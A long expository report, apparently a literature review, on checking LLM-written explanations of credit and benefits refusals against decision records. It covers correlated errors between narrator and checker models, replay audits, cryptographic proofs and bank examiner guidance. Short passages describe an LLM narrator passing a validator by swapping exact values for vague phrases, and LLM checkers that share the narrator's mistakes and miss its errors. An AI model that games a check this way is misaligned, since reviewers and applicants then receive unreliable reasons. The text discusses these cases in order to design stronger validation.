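Claude and GPT-5 could find the right answer in the original prompt once they knew where the error was, while the other three models did much better when the critic gave them the answer. The rule-based critic did about as well as the LLM critic, so a lender has little reason to pay for the LLM. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, even when the researchers allowed nine. Explanations of eight features ended up less accurate than explanations of four, which is another reason to keep letters short.

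The coherence agent undid most of the gains. It suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes suggested reversing a factor's direction to fit common sense. The researchers thought the agent had improved fluency, but they judged this only by reading examples. They did not measure whether correcting the facts made the text less fluent.

In many of the remaining errors, the evaluator had misread a correct explanation, often because it couldn't rank factors described as having a "slight" or "minor" effect. A majority vote of five LLMs reduced Claude's error count in the simplest design from three to one, but it made DeepSeek's results worse in some designs because DeepSeek read the texts better than the other voters.

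The study provides less evidence about false explanations that pass, which the researchers left out because an earlier validation of the method had found none. In the main experiments, the same LLM wrote, extracted and criticised, and the evaluator that guided the revisions also produced the final counts. Any error the evaluator couldn't detect would therefore be missing from the table.

### Validation by code alone

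Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, avoid the need for an LLM extractor by making the narrator write in a format that code can check. Their system, from October 2026, tells a fraud analyst why one payment has a different risk score from similar past payments. Software finds the ten most similar payments whose scores differ from the target's by at least 0.2, and computes for each feature

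difference = SHAP value for this payment − average SHAP value for the ten

Each piece of evidence gets an identifier, which the LLM must attach to the claims that rely on that evidence. An ordinary program then checks the text's format and whether the recorded evidence supports its claims. If the text fails, the LLM gets one chance to revise it.

All 900 runs, three for each of 300 payments, passed. In a separate test, the program accepted 39 supported statements and rejected deliberately false ones. The same LLM without the workflow found a suitable comparison group in only 16 of 900 runs and never attached identifiers, but nobody had told it to do either. Dou and Cao point out that text that passes is consistent with the recorded evidence but may still be wrong as a business judgement. They used only one simulated dataset.

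In one of their cases, a payment had a risk score of 0.93, and the unguided LLM correctly named its amount as the strongest factor. But the amount had also raised the scores of the comparison payments, so it couldn't explain the difference, whereas the customer's average spending over the past day and week could. A lender's validator has the same problem if it ranks reasons against all applicants when the letter compares the person with those who barely passed. The validator therefore has to take the reference group from the decision record.

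### Replaying the advice

Advice is about an application that nobody has submitted, so the validator can't check it against stored contributions alone and has to rerun the scorecard.

Suppose the letter to the applicant with 155 points says that lower card balances would bring approval. The validator first raises the points for utilisation from 30 to 55, the average among people who just pass. The total is then 180, still below the pass mark of 200, so an improvement of that size wouldn't bring approval. But no row of the scorecard awards 55 points, so the validator should also test the actual rows. Only the row for utilisation below 20% leads to approval, so the validator should reject advice that doesn't give a target. Even reaching a tested target doesn't guarantee approval, since the lender may change the scorecard before the applicant tries again.

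Cheon and colleagues quantify this kind of test with a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to one feature alone that would lead to approval. If the applicant can move to either of the two better utilisation rows and only one leads to approval, the score is one half. In one of their credit examples, none of the four features with the largest SHAP values could help the applicant, because some, such as age, could not be changed and changing the others would have made no difference. Changes to two other features could have led to approval. Cheon and colleagues would put responsive features in the letter instead, but a US lender must still give the principal reasons, so it could only add the responsive features as separate advice.

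Explanations of benefits refusals can also mislead when a person fails several rules at once, since each may be enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing that has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. The LLM Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by the assets alone and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

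Arunkumar tested 141,750 explanations for refusals, written by 20 LLMs under seven sets of rules, three of them for US benefits. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited could turn the refusal into an approval without changing what the person had asked for. When several reasons applied, knowing whether the cited reasons were true did not help predict whether the explanation would pass (ROC-AUC 0.49). Of 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one reason, 37% failed. The strongest LLMs passed 92% to 99% of the time, and asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped the weaker ones. An LLM judge approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

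Step 3 of the validator would catch the housing error only if the record listed both rules. Software that stops at the first failed rule would record just one, so a benefits office should check every rule. For 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons in the three benefits programmes, there is no useful advice to give, because nothing the person could reasonably change would have overturned the refusal. These figures count every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not shares of real applicants.

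Replay can test reasons as well as advice. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, describe a system that splits a draft explanation into claims, edits the relevant inputs and reruns the model. If the model doesn't behave as a claim predicts, the system removes or rewrites the claim. They tested it on explanations of software agents playing a survival game, and scored each explanation by how often the behaviour it implied occurred in new situations. Checking raised the score from 0.17 to 0.46, whereas asking the LLM to reflect on its draft raised it only to 0.18. The system used 2.6 times as many tokens with checking as without. Checking didn't improve the score on three familiar tabular datasets (0.70 with checking and 0.71 without), where an LLM can often guess a model's behaviour from general knowledge.

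A lender with a scorecard should be careful with this method. Raising the 155-point applicant's length of history to the just-pass average would not bring approval, even though length of history is the main reason for the denial. A validator that kept a reason only if changing it reversed the outcome would therefore delete a true reason. The validator should check reasons by comparing points, and use replay outcomes only to test advice.

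### Errors that get through

The number of faulty letters that reach applicants is

letters × share with an error × share of those errors that the check misses

As a hypothetical example, if 5% of a lender's 100,000 letters contain an error and the check catches 90% of those, 500 faulty letters still go out.

LLM checkers vary widely in the share of errors they catch. In Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, the researchers found errors in 209 of the 940 explanations written by gpt-oss-20b, the best writer. The results table implies that one checker, Qwen3-30B, caught 182 of these errors, although the text gives 164. Another, DeepSeek-R1-14B, caught only nine but still had an overall accuracy of 76%, because most of the explanations were correct and it accepted almost all of them. A lender choosing a checker should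 therefore look at the share of errors it catches rather than its overall accuracy.

By the table's counts, 27 of the 740 explanations that Qwen accepted were wrong, or 3.6%, compared with 22% before checking. That is a large improvement but still far too many for refusal letters. A lender can estimate its own catch rate by planting known errors in correct letters, though the estimate may be too high. Qwen made no mistakes on a set of explanations with planted errors, but missed 13% of the errors that arose naturally. Sending drafts back also gives the narrator more chances to produce an error that the checker can't detect. The checker eventually accepted revised versions of 63 of 65 faulty explanations, but this doesn't prove that the revisions were right.

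The check is less useful if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the narrator. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if one model shares all of the other's mistakes. A correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, gives roughly 2.1%, four times the rate for independent errors.

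*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues, however, found little benefit in using a checker from another developer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Each model's error rate mattered more than its family.

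The check should leave as little as possible to the checker's judgement. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, GPT-4o-mini put checking-account status first in its letters about German loans, regardless of its actual rank. An LLM with the same bias might approve such a letter if asked whether it was a good explanation. If the LLM only has to report which factor the letter puts first, code can compare the answer with the record. The LLM should do this without seeing the correct ranking, which might influence how it reads the letter.

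Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A lender could ask the checker separately whether a letter presents utilisation as a weakness and whether it presents it as a strength. A checker that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. But the test can't detect a checker that consistently gives the wrong answer.

### Vague claims and tone

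A sentence like "your overall financial profile did not meet our standards" would pass a validator that checks only for false claims, because it contains no factor, value or rank to compare. The March 2026 study counts a missing value as correct, so a narrator could pass by replacing "14 months" with "fairly short". A lender can prevent both problems by requiring the text to include the approved name and exact value of each principal reason, and by rejecting any sentence that matches neither the record nor a list of approved sentences. Rejecting unmatched sentences also removes invented causes.

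Explicit wording makes the check more reliable. In the March study's simplest design, Claude sometimes replaced a vague description with a phrase like "second most impactful", and the evaluator then made fewer mistakes.

Tone is harder to check because the decision record contains nothing to compare it with. The differences between groups in the Antwerp study were too small to detect in a single letter, so a lender would have to compare averages over many letters, as that study did. A fixed opening and closing would leave less room for these differences.

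### Whether templates make the narrator unnecessary

A lender that trusts its template enough to send it whenever the LLM fails could send it to everyone. A scorecard has a limited number of factors, so staff can write and check a sentence for each one before sending any letters. The letters would then be as accurate as the record, and the lender would not need to run an LLM loop. Mermigkis and colleagues estimate that their loop needs five to seven LLM calls and about three minutes per explanation.

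*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) repeats the usual objection that templates are controllable but often sound unnatural and rigid, while LLM text is more fluent but prone to invention. Some evidence suggests that LLM text is easier to read. In Mermigkis and colleagues' tests, it lowered the reading level from about 22 years of schooling to 13. An LLM judge also scored the narrative in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' medical system above SHAP values. But both studies compared LLM text with raw technical output, not with a well-written template. Thirteen years of schooling is also too high for a letter to the general public, and staff could write a template at a lower level.

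On this evidence, a template is the better choice for the refusal letter itself. An LLM could still help staff draft the template's sentences, since staff can read all of them before use. It is more useful for replying to unforeseen questions, or when the reasons include a reviewer's notes. Those replies would need the validator, and a lender would send far fewer of them than refusal letters.

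## Auditing when the explanation and the decision come from different systems

A lender's own validator compares a letter with the decision record before the letter goes out. An auditor who reviews the decision later also has to check whether the record accurately describes how the lender made it. The auditor may be the lender's internal audit team, a firm the lender has hired, a government examiner or an outside researcher, and what they can find out depends mostly on what the lender lets them see.

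### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | Whether the wording is vague, or the same for everyone | Whether any stated reason is true |
| Letters and decision records | Whether each letter matches its record | Whether the record matches what decided the case |
| Letters, records and queries to the model | Whether the stored inputs give the stored score, and how the score changes with the inputs | Whether the lender used this model at the time, and what staff did after the scoring |
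| The model with its inputs, rules and overrides | Whether the outcome and the reasons follow from what the lender had on file | Whether the inputs were right, and whether reviewers recorded their real reasons |

Researchers use other names for some of these levels. *Access Denied* (2025) describes a typology in which *black-box access* lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, *white-box access* opens the whole model, and *grey-box access* falls in between. *Outside-the-box access* covers documents such as the developer's methodology and internal tests. An auditor who sees only the letters has much less than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it guarantees that the outputs reflect how the system behaves.

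An auditor who has a scorecard's points table and the stored inputs can recalculate the score without querying any system. But the auditor is still trusting the lender that this table was the one in use. The auditor can easily test that by submitting a few old applications to the live system.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that queries alone are not enough, since white-box access lets auditors interpret the model more thoroughly and outside-the-box access lets them examine how the developer built it. White-box access adds a great deal for a large neural network but very little for a scorecard, because an auditor can work out how a scorecard behaves from a few queries. Suppose a scorecard has ten factors with five rows each. The auditor submits one application, then changes one factor at a time to each of its four other rows. After 41 queries, the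 auditor can predict the total for all 9.8 million combinations of rows. This works only if the system returns the total rather than just a yes or no, and only if the model is purely additive, which the auditor would have to confirm with extra queries that change two factors together.

However, an auditor can't learn what happened outside the model by querying it. If a manager refused an application that the scorecard had passed, resubmitting the application will only show that the scorecard passes it.

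### How the record comes apart from the decision

Most mismatches can happen without bad intent. In one common kind of fault, a lender might update its scorecard on 1 March while the software that computes the reasons keeps using the old points table until 10 March. For nine days, the letters give reasons based on a scorecard the lender no longer uses. An auditor can detect this if the record holds both the score and the contributions, because contributions from the old table usually won't add up to a score from the new one. The auditor can't make this check if the lender stored only the final reasons.

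The averages used for comparison can also be out of date. The CFPB's comment 9(b)(2)-5 lets lenders calculate them while either developing or using the scoring system. Averages from three years ago may therefore be lawful, but an auditor who recalculates them from this year's applicants could get different reasons and wrongly report an error.

A second fault is to compute the reasons on a *surrogate*, a simpler model that usually agrees with the one that decides. Even when the two models agree on a prediction, their reasons can differ. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. Using German credit data, the researchers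 also generated changes that would have reversed a tree-based model's decision about a typical applicant. Fewer than half of those changes also reversed a logistic regression's decision. A lender that decided with the logistic regression but based its advice on the tree-based model would often recommend changes that didn't help.

Cut-off rules are harder to notice. Suppose a lender's software refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy before the scorecard runs, and nobody logs the rule. The pass mark is 200, but an applicant with 215 points and a bankruptcy is refused, and the reasons software lists the factors on which the applicant lost points. An auditor will see that something other than the score decided this case. When the same rule refuses an applicant with 155 points, the recomputed score also gives a refusal, so the audit finds nothing odd, even though the letter leaves out the bankruptcy,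 which the lender has to disclose. To catch this, the auditor has to work out what the refused applicants above the pass mark have in common, then check the refusals below it for the same factor.

Staff overrides that turn an approval into a refusal leave the same trace. Those that turn a refusal into an approval leave no refusal letter to check, but a pattern in who benefits could be relevant to discrimination.

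One vendor may send the lender a score and reason codes, while a second vendor's LLM turns the codes into sentences for the letter. If the first vendor changes what code 14 stands for and doesn't tell the second, every letter with that code will be false, even though each company's logs will show its own software working as intended. Chang (2026), in *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, warns mortgage lenders that AI decision systems may not give the same output twice, which limits audit trails across vendors. This is a serious problem for a component that makes the decision or supplies its inputs, but it matters much less for an LLM that only writes the letter, because the auditor doesn't need to generate the letter again if the lender has kept the one it sent.

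### Notices that a third party sends

Regulation B has rules for one arrangement of this kind, as when a car dealer sends a buyer's application to several lenders and the refusal may come back through the dealer. Under comment 9(g)-1, one notice can cover all the lenders if it names each of them. The notice must also either tell the applicant of the right to ask for the reasons or give each lender's primary reasons, identifying which lender they came from.

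Suppose one lender refused an applicant because of a short credit history, another because of the age of the car, and a third because of income. If an LLM merges these reasons into "your credit history, income and vehicle", the explanation lists three true factors but still fails, because the applicant can't tell which lender objected to what. An auditor working for only one of the lenders couldn't verify the whole letter, since the other two hold the remaining records.

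Under comment 9(g)-3, a lender is not liable for a third party's violation if it gave that party the necessary information accurately and on time, and maintains reasonable procedures to prevent such violations. A lender that gave an LLM narrator only the score and the outcome would not have supplied what the letter needed, and the reasons in the letter would be guesses. The second condition resembles the one for inadvertent errors in a notice, so here too the lender would need to check finished letters.

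It is less clear whether the comment protects a lender that hires an LLM company to write the lender's letters. The comment appears in commentary on applications submitted through a third party, and someone who applies directly to a bank has not used one. Such a bank would be unwise to rely on the protection.

### Why an explanation is weak evidence

An auditor who skips the records and judges the model by its explanations takes a risk, because explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used explanation methods in their work, and 21 said they had often seen such disagreements. One recalled an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against it.

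The researchers then measured the disagreement. Two of their measures are

feature agreement = number of factors in both top-k lists / k

rank agreement = number of factors in the same position in both top-k lists / k

If two methods each list four factors and share three of them, but only one of the shared factors is in the same position on both lists, feature agreement is 0.75 and rank agreement is 0.25. A refusal letter depends mainly on feature agreement, though the order of its reasons depends on rank agreement.

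Researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on several datasets, including German credit data with 20 features and the COMPAS data with seven. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave feature rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, perhaps because it has more features on which the methods can differ. When the researchers showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts, in 86% of the answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

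Even logistic regression produced some disagreement between explanation methods, although usually no more than the neural network did. For a factor with weight k in a linear model, a gradient-based method gives k itself, which is how fast the score changes with the factor. SHAP gives k(x − average), which is how far this applicant's value moved the score. An applicant with average card utilisation therefore gets k from the first method and zero from the second, however large k is. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The two comparisons in comment 9(b)(2)-5 are of the second kind, so a lender that ranked its reasons by gradient could be giving accurate figures that don't measure what the commentary describes.

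Bordt and colleagues also ask who chooses the explanation method. They distinguish *cooperative* settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from *adversarial* ones, in which the parties' interests conflict. A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest. It also has many explanations to choose from, because it picks the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true internal reason that an outsider could use to check the bank's choice. On the German credit data, they found that for any one applicant, more than 100 different sets of changes would each have reversed the decision of a common type of model.

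Auditors also can't rely on an explanation just because it looks sensible. In a test on breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. People can also design explanations to hide what a model relies on, so harmless-looking reasons are poor evidence that the model is harmless.

An auditor or a group of users could query many decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove that a successful audit can take an extremely large number of queries when the model has many features. A refused applicant has only one decision and one letter to compare.

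Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor with query access should drop the explanations and test the decisions directly. This seems right for discrimination, because an auditor can check whether a factor affects outcomes by changing it. *XAudit* (2022) partly supports using explanations, because in its experiments they considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. But it leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future work, so only an auditor who already has grounds to trust the explanations can rely on this saving.

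The conclusion doesn't apply to refusal letters, because there the auditor is checking the explanation itself. A lender can have a fair and accurate scorecard and still break the law with a false letter. The argument about missing true reasons is also much weaker for a scorecard, where the lender's only real choice is the reference group. An auditor should ask for dated evidence that the lender chose that group before making the decisions.

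### A replay audit

The direct way to test the letters is to rerun the past decisions. An audit of a lender that uses a scorecard could go as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of refusals from the list of all applications and outcomes. Drawing it from the archive of decision records would miss every case that has no record.
2. For each case, retrieve the stored inputs, and the points table, pass mark, cut-off rules and reference averages in force on that day.
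3. Recompute the score and the outcome. Set aside any case in which either differs from what happened.
4. Derive the principal reasons from the recomputed points, using the lender's stated method.
5. Compare them with the letter the applicant received, rather than a draft or the narrator's log.
6. Trace each mismatch to its cause, and search for other cases with the same one.

For the applicant with 155 points, step 3 confirms the refusal. In step 4, the comparison with people who just passed shows the largest shortfall in length of history, followed by card utilisation and then payment history. If the lender's method is to report the two largest shortfalls, the letter has to give length of history and card utilisation. A letter that gave payment history and card utilisation would be a mismatch, even though the applicant lost points on both.

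The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a mismatch. A missing principal reason and an invented factor clearly count. Giving two true reasons in the wrong order is a milder fault, and it makes sense to count such cases separately.

Suppose the auditor replays 300 random refusals and finds no mismatch. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of drawing 300 clean cases would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

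p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If an audit finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. For a lender that sends 100,000 refusals a year, a clean audit of 300 is therefore compatible with up to about 1,000 false letters a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases. Checking that many by hand would be slow, but software can do the arithmetic in steps 2 to 4 for every letter the lender has ever sent. Only step 5 requires a person or an LLM to read the text, and if the letters use templates, software can do that step too by matching strings.

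The bound also applies only to the overall mismatch rate. If 5% of refusals come from the grey band, where a reviewer decides, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Finding no mismatches among those 15 gives an upper bound of 18% for that group, which offers hardly any assurance about the cases most likely to go wrong. The auditor should sample each route to refusal separately: the scorecard, each cut-off rule, the grey band and overrides.

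Replay can't test the inputs or a person's judgement. If an LLM misread the end date of a job contract, the replay will repeat the mistake, so the auditor has to check part of the sample against the applicants' documents. The auditor can't replay a reviewer's judgement, but can check that the reviewer wrote down a reason at the time and that the letter gives the same one.

### Cryptographic proofs of an explanation

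Replay requires the lender to show someone its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for applicants to check an explanation while the model stays secret. The lender publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can't later produce different weights that fit the same string. The lender then uses a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that it carried out a calculation correctly on the committed weights, again without revealing them.

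The explanation comes from LIME, a post-hoc method that generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The largest weights in that linear model are the explanation. Since the artificial applicants affect the explanation, the bank must not be able to pick them. *ExpProof* therefore generates them from two random numbers, one that the bank commits to beforehand and one that the applicant sends with the query. The proof shows only that the linear model is close to the best possible fit, which takes less computation than repeating the fitting.

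The tests used three datasets, two of them about credit, and a server with 64 processors. BorderLIME is a variant of LIME for applicants far from the borderline, whose artificial neighbours would all get the same decision. It searches for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there.

| Cost per explanation | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
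| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of ordinary LIME took about 1.5 minutes. At that speed, 100,000 refusals would keep one such server busy for about 104 days, which a large bank could afford. Checking a proof takes so little computation that a phone can do it. However, the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, compared with the 140 in Davis and colleagues' credit study. Converting the networks' weights to a format that the proof software accepts also reduced accuracy by about 1%. The results don't establish how much computation a proof would need for a model of realistic size.

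Yadav and colleagues note that a valid proof doesn't cover how the bank trained the model, and that an explanation also has to be faithful and stable, which a proof of correct calculation can't guarantee. LIME is an approximation, and proving that the bank computed it correctly doesn't improve the approximation. In a credit system, the proof also wouldn't show that the inputs were right, that the model rather than a cut-off rule or a manager decided the case, or that an LLM's letter matched the explanation. And LIME's weights are closer to the gradient k than to the shortfalls that Regulation B describes, so the proof could certify a correct calculation of something other than those shortfalls.

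A lender with a scorecard probably doesn't need most of this, because the contributions are exact without LIME and an auditor bound by confidentiality can redo the sum. But the commitment is worth using on its own. If the lender deposits a commitment to each new points table, pass mark and set of rules on the day they take effect, an auditor can later confirm that the versions used in the replay are the original ones and that nobody changed them before the audit.

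### What US bank examiners are told to look for

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, and it lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers.

The OCC's supervisory framework, as summarized by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), has sixteen components, several of which would help someone auditing a scorecard with a narrator. A bank may document what each system is for, which data it can use and what it is allowed to do, and the bank's inventory may link those limits to an owner and to monitoring. An entry for a narrator could state that it receives only the principal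 reasons and can't change an outcome, and an auditor could then test both statements. The appropriate amount and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This is useful for catching false letters, because most letters will be accurate and an average could hide the few that aren't.

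The framework discusses explaining outcomes only briefly. A bank's legal obligations stay the same, but the complexity and opacity of these systems may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. Explainability is also one factor a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk.

The OCC's supervisory framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

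The OCC also explains in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, while the principles in another bulletin, 2026-13, apply to other models. The OCC had updated its guidance on those other models in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A scorecard and the LLM that explains its decisions therefore fall mainly under different documents. An examiner could find the scorecard well validated and the LLM well monitored without comparing a letter with a score.

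The framework's approach to risk could make this more likely. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By analogy, a bank might put a narrator in a low-risk tier because it "only writes". But the letter is a legal notice to a member of the public. The OCC asks banks and examiners to consider the consequences of an error, and here those consequences are a reason for a higher tier.

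Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that the OCC had not addressed the risk that AI models reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Phillip Basil of Better Markets added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

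The text partly supports the charge of inconsistency. The OCC states that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for these systems, but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, it suggests in another component that the board and senior management may establish one. The point about responsibility is more a matter of degree, because the OCC mentions identifying accountable executives in the same component, though only as something a bank may do.

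In August, Better Markets (2026) had already objected that the gap in the April guidance lets banks govern generative and agentic AI by themselves. An opinion piece in American Banker was more sympathetic to the regulators. It agreed that the old framework fitted LLMs badly, but warned that removing it without a replacement was dangerous. It also predicted that examiners would keep asking banks how they test these systems, so guidance without legal force may still shape what banks do.

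A week before it criticized the OCC, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. The guarantee adds less than it seems to, since the law already requires specific and accurate reasons, as the group noted in its August paper. The audits would add more, because nobody can tell from a letter alone whether its reasons are true. But they would have to cover the letters as well as the model, because an audit of only the model would not find a letter that software wrote from last month's points table.

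## How readers respond to narrated reasons

Whether an explanation is good depends on what the reader needs it for. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that an explanation will be useful to its reader, and explanations can be very popular without being faithful.

| Reader | What a good explanation should let them do | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Correct a wrong input, contest a bad rule, or improve their chances next time | Whether they challenge wrong decisions and accept right ones |
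| The employee who can override the model | Spot a bad decision | Whether they reject wrong advice and follow right advice |
| The committee that reads a drafted memo | See the evidence for and against the loan | Whether the committee's decision changes when only the memo changes |

### Applicants who can use a sentence but not a table

Many applicants know little about credit. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on how people interpret AI explanations, 29% of the 316 participants reported negligible or no knowledge of credit applications. A table of contributions may not help such readers, even if it is accurate.

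The best evidence for narration is *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values from a random forest into short stories, then asked 68 people to play the role of a bank employee assessing the model's credit decisions. Each person answered four kinds of question twice, once from a story and once from a SHAP plot.

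| Question | With a story | With a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the reasons for the assessment? | 84% correct | 34% correct |
| How would changing two factors affect the decision? | 65% correct | 49% correct |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 68% correct | 62% correct |
| Would you lend? | 44% agreed with the model | 44% agreed with the model |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the first is very large. Some of that difference could come from easier cases, since every question was about a different applicant. The second question is the closest to what a refused applicant needs to improve, and about a third of people got it wrong even with a story. The last question has no right answer, but the answers suggest that people could follow the model's reasons without adopting its decision.

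The experiment strongly supports putting reasons into sentences, but it gives weaker support for having an LLM write them, because no participant read sentences made from a template.

### Correcting an input and contesting a rule

The largest experiment on contesting decisions comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants, and to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision. They warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes, and paid them for correct answers.

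Each person saw one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data the algorithm could have used, next to the average for past applicants. The second listed only the factors it did use, with their importance and direction. The third added averages and data sources to those factors, and the fourth also stated the exact rule. The table shows the share of people who judged each refusal correctly.

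| Refusal | All available data | Factors used | Factors, averages and sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong because of a false record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong because one factor decided everything | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong because the algorithm ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Nearly everyone caught the false record, a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. They could catch it only because the explanation included the value the algorithm had used. A US letter that gave only "collection accounts" as the reason, as Regulation B allows, would leave them much less to check.

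People found it harder to contest the algorithm's logic, and harder still when they had a fuller account of it. In the table's third refusal, the algorithm rejected someone who earned £180,000 and used 11% of their available credit, purely because of past debt collection accounts. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who could see the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. People who saw only the data had no rule to check, so they had to form their own view of the applicant. They accepted the correct refusal just as often as those who saw the rule, so they weren't simply more suspicious.

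The two logic errors are less clear-cut than the false record because Belton and colleagues called a refusal wrong if their own model predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A cautious lender might still refuse someone with recent collections. All four explanations were tables, so the experiment tested the content of explanations rather than their wording. A fluent letter about the rule would probably have the same effect, though nobody has tested that.

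None of this justifies withholding the true reasons, which the law requires lenders to give anyway. A lender could also use ordinary code to list the other data it held, so that the applicant could notice what the scorecard had ignored. But Belton and colleagues didn't test showing the reasons together with all the unused data, so the list might not help.

### The employee who can override the model

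An employee who reviews a model's decisions is useful mainly when the model is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether explanations help people notice such errors. The 306 participants, recruited online, judged ten loan applications. They decided on each one alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right 70% of the time.

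One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. They did this through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that also brought up the user's own reasons, or an assistant running on GPT-4. Two of the measures separate good reliance from bad:

self-reliance = correct first answers kept / correct first answers that the advice contradicted

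AI reliance = switches to correct advice / wrong first answers that the advice contradicted

| What people used | Self-reliance | AI reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Chat with the user's own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% |
| LLM assistant | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% |

When the advice was wrong, people using the LLM assistant who had initially answered correctly gave up their answer about nine times in ten. All the explanations lowered self-reliance, but the assistant lowered it significantly more than the dashboard did, even though both used the same explanation methods. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Sessions with the assistant took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for advice alone.

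Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by always accepting the advice, so people should follow it more often if accuracy is the only goal. But an employee who always accepts the advice adds nothing, and a bank that counts on that employee as a safeguard would be wrong about how its process works.

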